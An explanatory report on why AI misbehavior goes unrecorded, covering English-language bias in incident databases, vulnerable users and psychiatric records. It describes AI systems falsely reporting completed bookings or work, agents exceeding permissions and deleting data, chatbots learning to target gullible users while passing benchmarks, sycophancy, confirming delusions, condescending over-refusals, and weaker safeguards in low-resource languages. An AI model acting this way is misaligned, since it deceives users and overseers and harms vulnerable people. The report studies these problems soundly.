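Researchers often can't measure the skew in their own data because they didn't record where each incident happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* draws on AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC, which it describes as relying predominantly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. It does not record the country of each incident, and it warns against treating its figures as global.

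### How English got into the databases

Until August 2022, every report in the AIID was in English. That month, McGregor and Varela (2022) announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that the database would accept reports in 133 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu. Software would tag each report with its original language and translate it into the website's languages, at first only English and Spanish.

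McGregor and Varela explained the difference between 133 languages and two by "expediency and caution". Translating buttons and descriptions takes time, and many of the AIID's collaborators knew English and Spanish well enough to correct mistakes. In their tests, machine translations between those two languages were understandable but awkward, and they didn't trust the software at all with the languages it handled worst.

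They also gave an example in which an AIID contributor pointed Google's camera translator at a book by South Korea's first culture minister. The title means roughly "that, that", or something on the tip of the tongue, but the software translated it as an obscenity, probably because the word is also slang. An English speaker would see that something was wrong but would need a Korean speaker to find out what. A wrong translation that reads smoothly is harder to catch, and a user who depends on the tool to read a medicine label or an official letter would probably not notice it.

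Accepting other languages did little to bring in reports. Two and a half years after the announcement, Richards and colleagues still found almost only English media reports. Someone with a Hausa newspaper article could submit it, but they had to know that the AIID existed and find their way through a site in a foreign language. Translation software helps only once a contributor has reached the site with an article to submit.

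English-language reports can describe events elsewhere. The AIID includes a 2018 incident in which a Chinese system publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after a camera detected her face in an advertisement on a bus. It also lists Chinese chatbots that questioned the Communist Party in 2017. These entries have 24 and 16 reports, while the average entry has about five. Such cases are strange or political enough to interest editors in London and New York, unlike a chatbot that gives bad tax advice in Vietnamese.

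It is unclear which languages AIM covers today. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, specifies that AIM's news supplier processes articles in English. The OECD's description of the current method names no languages. *Learning from AI incidents*, a post on the student blog The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy, reports second-hand that the AI researcher Marko Grobelnik told an OECD conference that AIM could miss incidents reported only in other languages and needed to expand beyond English.

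Recent entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) suggest that its coverage has expanded. Its front page showed 20 entries dated November 9 and 10, 2026. Ten were from countries where most people speak a language other than English: three from South Korea and one each from Serbia, Turkey, China, Bulgaria, Germany, Norway and Spain. Eight came from the United States, Britain and Australia, one came from India, and one had no country. Several were local stories that few English-language papers would carry, such as a Bulgarian ombudsman's objections to a bill on disability assessments. AIM's news supplier may be reading the Bulgarian press, or it may have found that story in a Bulgarian agency's English service.

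None of the 20 came from Africa or Latin America. The two clearest cases of misbehavior were both from English-speaking countries. Claude deleted a Chicago law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website. Two days of entries are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a database can include scams and job losses from many countries while its misbehavior cases still come from English-speaking ones.

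AIM has one rule meant to help with geography, which ranks articles about an event by their outlet's standing in its own country. The OECD wants this to balance popular outlets with fair representation. A language model then writes the entry's title, summary and country from the top three articles, so the rule only affects how AIM describes events it has already found.

### News differs within one language too

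Even a database that covered every country's English-language press equally well would get a different picture of AI from each. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language online articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the negative effects of AI that each article described and sorted them into seven categories of risk. On a sample that the researchers had labeled by hand, its sorting agreed closely with theirs (a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

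The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered four of the categories. One article can fall into several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
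| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The countries differed by more than chance would explain in six of the seven categories, all except privacy and security. Stories about inequality and job losses were far more common in the South African press than in the Israeli press. That may be because AI does more of this harm in South Africa or because South African journalists care more about it, and we can't tell which from article counts. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid helps explain its attention to discrimination.

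Misbehavior falls mostly into two of the remaining categories. One covers safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems, and its share of articles was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). The other covers over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions. It received the least attention of any category, at 9.3% of articles overall and 10.8% in Britain, where its share was highest. A story about a chatbot that slowly makes someone dependent on it would be hard to get published in any of the six countries.

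The study is itself skewed toward American sources. Allaham and colleagues took their 40 search terms from *New York Times* articles (31 terms) and from articles in the AIID (nine), so the search could have missed stories that described AI in words peculiar to the Indian press. About 64% of the articles in the final analysis were American. The researchers could also download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, because the rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. They chose English partly so that they could check the results themselves, a sensible reason that probably also explains why many other studies of AI incidents have stayed in English.

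### Do models behave worse outside English?

AI systems may misbehave more often in some languages than in others, so the unrecorded cases may differ from the recorded ones. Iradukunda writes that researchers have found models to be less safe in low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training and testing. The models are more likely to give advice on harmful aims such as building bombs or financial fraud, because safety measures don't carry over well to many of these languages. Many low-resource languages are spoken in Africa, but their speakers also live elsewhere, so the problem isn't confined to the continent.

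Her post gives no rates, so it supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size. It also concerns people who ask for something harmful, not a Yoruba speaker who wants honest advice about a fever. A model could reliably refuse to discuss bombs in Yoruba and still give worse medical answers in Yoruba than in English. To measure that gap, researchers would have to put the same questions to the same model in both languages and have fluent speakers judge the answers. Translating the answers into English for grading is cheaper, but translation can correct mistakes or introduce new ones.

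Where the press is weaker, a chatbot's misbehavior can look rarer even if it is more common. If a chatbot misbehaved three times as often in Hausa as in English, but each Hausa case were one-tenth as likely to become public, it would appear to misbehave less than a third as often in Hausa. A developer that set its priorities by public complaints would then give Hausa low priority.

People who receive harmful answers are especially unlikely to report them. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that members of Boko Haram, a terrorist group active around Lake Chad, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks and work on weapons. The models' developers didn't intend this, but the members had no reason to report it. Gaps in African reporting also matter elsewhere, because people all over the world use the same six products and a failure documented in Nigeria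 is a warning for other countries.

### Four cases that crossed over

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its answers publicly on X when users address it there. On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of those answers. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). A Turkish expert on internet law put the number of posts at about 50. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) called it the first official censorship of Grok anywhere.

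The Turkish case was easy to see because the posts were public, a court issued a decision, and an international news agency reported it. But the complaint came from the state. Turkish courts often block websites, and a prosecutor looking for insults to the president will not pursue the chatbot's other failures. Whether the posts count as misbehavior depends on what the users had asked for. If a user asked for an insult and got one, Grok may have broken Turkish law without acting against that user.

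In early January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan posted on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao had insulted them twice within two hours while they were asking for help with code. The post included screenshots and a screen recording. Tencent apologized in the comments and blamed a rare anomaly in the model's output, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). The company said its system logs showed no sign that a human had written the replies. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) translates part of one reply, in which Yuanbao asked the user, "Why are you so annoying?"

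The user's case was easy to report because the evidence was visual, the prompts were harmless, and the developer confirmed the exchange within about a day. The story was also funny and involved a very large company. The Chinese outlet IThome covered it, and on January 5 TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) relayed the story in English. TechNode mentions several users with screenshots, while the other accounts mention only one.

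Both databases list the case. The AIM entry, OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), is dated January 4, a day before TechNode's article, so AIM may have picked up the story from the Chinese press. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1382* cites only one report, from the American site Business Insider. The AIID would probably have no entry if no English-language outlet had covered the insults.

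The AIID's English entry says that Tencent found "no human intervention while it investigated and optimized the model", which is ambiguous. Tencent had denied that a human wrote the insults. But in the Japanese version, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1382*, Tencent says that no human intervened during the investigation and optimization. That version is labeled as a machine translation. A Japanese reader who relies on it gets an inaccurate account of what a Chinese company said about a Chinese conversation, because the statement was translated by way of English.

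The search of X by Shaffer Shane and colleagues covered the month in which Jianghan complained, but it couldn't have found the original post, because China blocks X and Chinese users post on RedNote, Weibo and other domestic platforms. A similar search of those platforms, with Chinese search terms, would reach many AI users whom the English-language studies hardly cover.

The second known case of Yuanbao insulting a user received less attention. In February 2026, a user in Xi'an asked it for a personalized New Year picture and, after several rounds of changes, got one with insulting words on it. AIM covers the case in OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026). The AIID's January entry lists no near-identical cases as variants, and the three similar incidents suggested by the site's software date from 2016 to 2018. The February case is probably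 missing from the AIID, unless an editor filed it separately under a very different description.

In the last case, culture is a bigger barrier than language. OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026), an AIM entry, describes a user of Feiya, a Chinese accounting app with a built-in chatbot, who recorded buying clothes for their father. The app compared the clothes to funeral attire. Users complained and canceled their memberships, and the company apologized and tightened its content checks. The remark contains no swear word or threat, and a literal English translation could pass for a clumsy joke about taste. People who grew up in China would recognize talk of a living parent's burial clothes as a serious insult, but a contributor or classifier without that knowledge might well leave the incident out.

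## Why do vulnerable users rarely produce public reports?

The user whom Yuanbao insulted saw at once that something was wrong and had little to lose by posting the screenshots. Vulnerable users, who are less able than others to recognize, resist or report harm, often don't see the problem or have more to lose by making it public. A child or a person in a mental health crisis can therefore have a far worse exchange with a chatbot and leave no public record of it.

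Vulnerable users may not see the exchange as harmful. A man convinced that his neighbors are spying on him may feel he is finally being taken seriously when a chatbot agrees. Other users are attached to the chatbot and could lose it if they complain. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and the company now trains its model to encourage such users to connect with other people. Users who dread that change are unlikely to file a report that could lead to it.

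Shame probably matters too. A programmer who posts an agent's log may reveal some messy code, but a person who posts a conversation about wanting to die reveals that wish along with the chatbot's reply. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, describes cases in which clinicians knew that a patient used a chatbot but not what the patient had told it. People who keep this from their own psychiatrist are unlikely to post it on X.

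Children may not know there is anyone to tell, and may be hiding the chats from their parents, the people most likely to act on them. Some of the people harmed most have died and so cannot report what happened.

Even a user who wants to complain may have no single damning reply to show. OpenAI describes signs of danger as subtle and spread across messages, sometimes inside otherwise ordinary conversations. A screenshot of one or two replies may look harmless. If the user stays silent, the case becomes public only when a relative, a lawyer or a clinician takes it up.

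### What a week of Claude conversations contained

The most detailed evidence on how often chatbots lead people astray comes from a developer's logs. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which runs Claude.ai.

The team measured "disempowerment potential," the risk that a conversation leads users to believe false things, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They measured risk rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

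Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and for circumstances that might make it worse, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to Claude. Software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chat. The table uses the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

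| Rating | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that the user is vulnerable | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Only the first row comes close to measuring misbehavior, because a severe rating there required Claude to confirm a delusional belief or supply fabricated information. The ratings for values and actions depend heavily on how much users hand over to Claude, which they may want to do.

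At that rate, about 1,140 conversations in the sample involved severe belief distortion. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were conspiring against the user, using words like "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Claude mostly endorsed what users already believed and seldom invented anything, so these users had no obvious error to catch. The study didn't add individual cases to the public record either, because it describes the conversations only in groups to protect privacy.

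The exact rates are uncertain. The first screening missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "moderate" is within one level of "severe".

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe distortion more often when the user seemed more vulnerable, and risky conversations with more vulnerable users more often contained signs of actual harm. However, one model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text, and a frightened account of persecution is likely to score high on both. The correlation therefore can't show that Claude treats vulnerable people worse. Experiments that vary only the user can test this more directly.

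About 40% of conversations were about software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The users best placed to publicize misbehavior, such as programmers, thus spend much of their time where this kind of problem is rare.

If all chatbots behaved like Claude and held 100 million conversations a day, the team's rates would imply about 76,000 daily conversations with severe belief distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Other chatbots attract different people and behave differently, so these are only rough estimates.

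### Users liked many of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. A developer that looked for problems in conversations rated thumbs-down would tend to miss these conversations.

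The ratings reversed when the conversation contained signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments, with the share of thumbs-up ratings falling well below average. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages Claude drafted to relatives, former partners or romantic interests, and many regretted it immediately. They expressed this regret in their conversations with Claude, where only Anthropic could find it.

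Part of this reversal comes from the method, because the classifier identified such cases partly by looking for regret, and people who express regret are less likely to press thumbs-up. The result doesn't show that everyone who acts on bad advice ends up unhappy with it.

People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, because they still rated their conversations above average. In another group of about 50 cases, users had acted on beliefs that Claude endorsed by canceling subscriptions, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, and most kept believing. Someone who messages a former partner gets an answer, often within hours, but someone who believes in a secret conspiracy may never see it tested in a way they accept.

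In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs of actual belief distortion and 0.018% showed signs of actual action distortion. The team considers these figures lower bounds because Claude can detect the consequences only if a user comes back and mentions them.

The feedback sample is limited because few people press the feedback buttons, they rate whole conversations instead of single replies, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion also rose during the year, but the team can't say why. As Claude got better at ordinary tasks, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

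The team then tested a preference model, a program trained on people's preferences to predict which answers they will like. Developers use such programs in training AI models. The team used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to elicit distorting replies from Claude. The answers it picked were distorting about as often as those picked without it, so it was no better than the users at identifying distorting replies.

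### Four million bad answers and four people

The best-known figures on chatbots and suicide also come from a developer. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

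These conversations are so rare that detecting them is error-prone, as OpenAI acknowledges. For example, if 1 in 1,000 users were in danger, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.19% of users, and about half of those would not be in danger.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate that chatbots in the United States handled 2.4 million suicide-related conversations badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They took the 18% of ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users who are in the United States, scaled up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and multiplied by the 0.15% and by the share of bad answers in OpenAI's tests. The table repeats the calculation for the first and last months. Its last two rows are rounded and do not appear in the paper.

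| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | about 850 million |
| Weekly users of all chatbots in the US | about 34 million | about 243 million |
| Share of bad answers | 60% | 8% |
| Suicide-related conversations in the month | about 230,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Of these, badly answered | about 140,000 | about 130,000 |

The method gives about 4 million suicide-related conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, including those that went well. The team assumed that the share of bad answers fell from 60% through July 2025 to 20% in August and September and 8% from October. Most of the 4 million bad cases in 2025 therefore fall in the first seven months, when use was growing and the answers hadn't yet improved.

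The estimates are probably too high, because OpenAI built its tests from conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It warns that error rates in them "are not representative of average production traffic", and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning. If ordinary conversations went badly a tenth as often as the test conversations, the estimates would drop to 240,000 and 400,000.

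The estimate of 243 million users also looks high. Pew's February 2026 survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots, which is roughly 130 million people. Teenagers explain a little of the gap, and the method counts anyone who uses two chatbots as two users.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs, and companion chatbots that teenagers use may respond worse than ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium.

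Calculating a reporting rate requires dividing the four people whom AIM recorded as harmed in 2025 by the number of people physically harmed after bad answers. These 4 million conversations can't replace that number, because most of them presumably ended without injury and one person can have dozens. The table shows how much the reporting rate depends on the number harmed, using invented shares and assuming that each harmful answer affected a different person.

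| If this share of bad answers led to physical harm | People harmed in 2025 | Share that AIM recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the true share were known, someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to each injury, and the person best able to answer that may have died.

### Children in the record

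A 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12% used them for emotional support. But children's encounters with AI become public mostly through adults. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counts only events made public through credible reporting, such as a regulator's action, a lawsuit or investigative journalism. Of its 1,331 child-related incidents, 1,143 (86%) came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The record of harmed children therefore largely reflects what journalists chose to cover.

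The researchers, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, included an incident if AI played a material part, at least one affected person was under 18, and the report had enough detail to classify it. The requirement for detail favors cases that a court, regulator or reporter had already investigated. Two team members coded each incident. They agreed well enough on the type of harm to support tentative conclusions, but less well on what had failed.

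In many of the incidents, the AI system did not misbehave toward its user. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The app did what its users wanted, and the girls had never used it. The team found that harm to children was linked more often to misuse, poor oversight or product deployment than to model defects.

A child who uses the system is often not the person who accepted the terms, set up the account or could seek redress. In one incident, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI persona. The researchers point out that such a relationship can develop without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A parent who looked at one evening's chat might see nothing alarming, and after a death the family has to find and get access to the conversations before anyone can connect them with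 what happened.

Lawsuits can make such conversations public, but only for some families. A lawyer is more likely to take a case that involves a death, a wealthy company and a surviving transcript than one about a teenager who gradually stopped seeing friends. Even when families sue, a settlement usually means there is no trial, so some of the evidence may never become public. Character.AI and Google, for example, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' mental health and suicides, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite.

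### What psychiatrists write down

Clinicians see people who don't report anything themselves. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the Danish researchers Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of a large psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsened delusions, which affected 11 patients.

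The service had treated about 54,000 patients, so the notes mention chatbots for about 0.2% of them. Chatbots are so common that far more than 0.2% of patients probably use them, which suggests that clinicians rarely ask about chatbots or rarely write down the answer. Clinicians also have more reason to mention a chatbot when it seems to have caused trouble, so 38 in 126 is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm the patients who use them.

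In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases only the tip of the iceberg, and the university reports a clear rise over time in notes that describe possible harm. The rise could reflect more harm, more chatbot use, or more clinicians who had read about the problem. The notes also can't establish that chatbots caused the harm, since worsening delusions may lead someone to turn to a chatbot.

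AIM lists the study as one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Its machine-written summary describes a study of 54,000 patients and leaves out the 38. A reader could conclude that the researchers observed harm on a much larger scale, and someone counting entries would find only one incident.

Clinicians also publish individual cases, such as *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, which describes a patient whose chatbot endorsed delusional beliefs. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors, not the main cause, and they urge colleagues to ask which models patients use, how often and for what. Such a case would not fit easily into most incident databases, because the harm has several causes and the company behind the chatbot may never hear of it.

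Relatives often come forward first. Since 2023, Østergaard has received many inquiries from chatbot users and especially from their families, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He wants clinicians to publish more case reports, with their patients' consent. Consent is ethically necessary, but requiring it excludes patients who are too ill to give it and those who see nothing wrong with what the chatbot told them. People who live alone, with no relative or psychiatrist to notice a change, are missing from all of these sources.

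### Who complains about fraud

Research on consumer fraud has examined victims' silence for much longer. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of instances, a figure also reported in Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies*. As that title suggests, far fewer complained to the government.

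More educated victims were more likely to complain. Latinos were less likely to complain than other groups, although the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. Anderson found no significant relationship between victims' age and whether they complained.

The result on education probably applies best to AI, since complaining about a chatbot also requires finding the right place and describing the problem clearly. It also fits the large share of college graduates among Reddit's users. The result on age gives reason not to assume that older people keep quiet by temperament. But they are much less likely than younger people to be on X, so their complaints about AI may go to places that researchers don't search.

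The 45% figure is a poor guide to how many chatbot users complain. Fraud victims in these surveys knew someone had cheated them, and many could hope to get their money back from a bank or a seller. Someone whose chatbot has encouraged a delusion has no refund to ask for and may not realize that anything is wrong. If only one in ten such users ever recognized the harm, and 45% of those complained to anyone outside their family, fewer than one in twenty would complain. Many of those complaints would go to the company, which doesn't have to publish them.

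According to Anderson, the FTC designed one of its surveys partly to check whether the complaints in its database, Consumer Sentinel, match what consumers experience. The survey questioned the public directly, including people who had never complained. A similar survey of chatbot users could find people who noticed a problem and told nobody. It would miss users who had died, and users who still believed what a chatbot told them would sincerely answer that nothing had gone wrong.

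## What kinds of misbehavior do these gaps probably hide?

Few public reports of AI misbehavior come from employees bound by contracts, people who write in languages that few database contributors read, or users who don't realize that a chatbot is harming them. The misbehavior they encounter probably differs from the deleted databases and hostile blog posts that attract attention. The table lists six kinds of misbehavior likely to be missing from the record. "Observed" means that someone has documented the behavior in that setting, "Experiments" means that researchers have only produced it in tests, and "Inferred" means that evidence from elsewhere gives reason to expect it.

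| Kind of misbehavior | Setting | Why nobody reports it | Does it happen there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of completed work | Automated business processes, such as claims handling | The report looks normal, and staff who find the error can't share the log | Inferred from coding sessions and experiments |
| Agents exceeding their permissions | Company systems | IT staff record a faulty change, and the employer controls the evidence | Observed, mainly at AI developers and in a few cases that leaked |
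| Weaker refusals and more false statements | Conversations in other languages, especially low-resource ones | People who got what they asked for don't complain, and English-language databases rarely pick up the rest | Experiments, with mixed results on false statements |
| Flattery and support for delusions | Private conversations | The user agrees with the chatbot | Observed in Claude.ai conversations and psychiatric records |
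| Worse or manipulative treatment of users who seem easy to influence | Customer service and personal advice | Users see only their own answers | Experiments |
| Slow harms with no single event | Months of ordinary use | There is no date, culprit or screenshot | Inferred, with support from short experiments |

### Work that only looks finished

An agent in a business process often reports to someone who can't see each step it took. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, recreated this situation by training chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for a booking, the booking tool returned an error, and the user saw only the chatbot's reply. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot claimed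 that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

The team then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying as a result, but learned to discourage users from booking instead. That is harder to detect, because a traveler with a false confirmation finds out at the airport, while one who stays home may never learn about the error.

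Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from coding, where Tang and colleagues found agents that misrepresented their progress to developers. The same models now work in offices, so similar false reports are likely there, but their frequency is unknown. Many office tasks also lack a quick check like running a program. For example, if an insurer's assistant says it checked documents it never opened, and one document in 200 contains a problem, 199 of every 200 false reports would have no visible consequence. The other would look like a claims handler's oversight.

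Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that people who use AI at work without approval may deliberately hide it, so such use rarely appears in incident reports even if it is common. An employee who secretly had a chatbot write a report can't easily complain that it invented the figures.

Agents that exceed their permissions are hard to spot because "permission" can mean either the access rights an agent has or what the staff wanted it to do. A company's software can block or log an agent that tries to open a forbidden file, but it can't enforce what the staff wanted. If an agent has the right to delete a folder and does so when nobody wanted it to, the system records an ordinary deletion. The AWS outage involving Kiro fits this description. Company surveys don't show how common such cases are.

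### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could learn to mistreat only some of its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, simulated users rated replies from the latest version of the model, and the team trained it further on the best- and worst-rated ones.

In one set of conversations, simulated users described a harmful temptation, such as returning to drug use. Most of them rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The background descriptions of this minority suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model didn't need to be told that these users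 were gullible.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The benchmark questions don't contain the cues that triggered the behavior, so more questions like them wouldn't have helped. The team also made safety examples up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

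A chatbot like this would also hardly appear in the public record, because it would give good advice to the confident users who might post a screenshot, and the users it harmed would like its replies.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The team argues that the same result would occur if only a small share of real users rewarded harmful answers. The Claude.ai study gives this some support, because users there gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. The harmful behavior also appeared in larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models date from 2024. The newer experiments described here test finished models instead of repeating the training, so they can't show whether commercial training has produced the same effect.

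### Poorer answers for people who seem less educated

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models answer the same question differently for different people. The study gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. It asked each question both on its own and after a short biography of the user, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

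On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English, with the largest drop for users who were both. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they weren't statistically significant. Claude also did worse on both sets for users from Iran, even when the biography described someone highly educated. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed about equally well for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

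Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It withheld answers on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and women's health that it gave to other people. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, and some imitated broken English. A user would notice the mockery, but couldn't tell from a polite refusal or a wrong answer that someone else had received the right one.

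The researchers acknowledge that the biographies exaggerate the effect. The biographies were partly caricatures, and few people start a chat by telling their life story. But chatbots can learn the same facts gradually, through features that store information about a user between conversations.

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) partly replicated the finding by putting users' self-descriptions before factual questions, and compared three Claude models in detail. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 88% of trivia questions correctly without a description but only 49% when the user seemed credulous. For the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 93% and 92%. On a harder set of factual questions, the newer model fell from 32% to 15% for credulous users and to 16% for skeptical ones. Because accuracy fell for both groups, the model wasn't simply giving worse answers to gullible people,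 and some descriptions of the user apparently interfered with its answers.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that newer model families also wrongly refuse harmless requests less often than older ones, except for Google's Gemma, where such refusals increased. The choice of model mattered more than the user's apparent race, gender or religion, though these still made a difference.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, varied how people write instead of how they describe themselves. They had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying fluency, then gave a sample to 34 openly available models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they did mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt's English, on a four-point scale, was associated with an answer 0.04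 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

These differences are small, and they come from a language model's scores, which correlated moderately with human judges' scores (0.55). A slightly worse letter is also more like poor service than misbehavior. Still, people who use a chatbot because their English is weak have trouble telling that its answer could have been better.

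### Softer judgments for lonely users

Chatbots also change their judgments when a user seems upset. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) took 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly, and showed each post to seven models twice, once as a stranger's story and once as the user's own. In one example, the narrator recognized a defendant during jury duty, said nothing, and pushed the other jurors to convict. A model called this highly unethical when the story was a stranger's, but criticized it much more mildly when it was the user's own.

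The models withheld between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the negative judgments they had made about strangers. GPT-5 withheld 41%. When the researchers added a note that the user had been feeling lonely, the share rose by 13 percentage points on average. A note about distress raised it by 10 points and a note that the user was joyful raised it by 8, so part of the effect comes from mentioning feelings at all. A background note barely changed Claude's share, but Claude withheld 16 points more criticism when users themselves said they were distressed.

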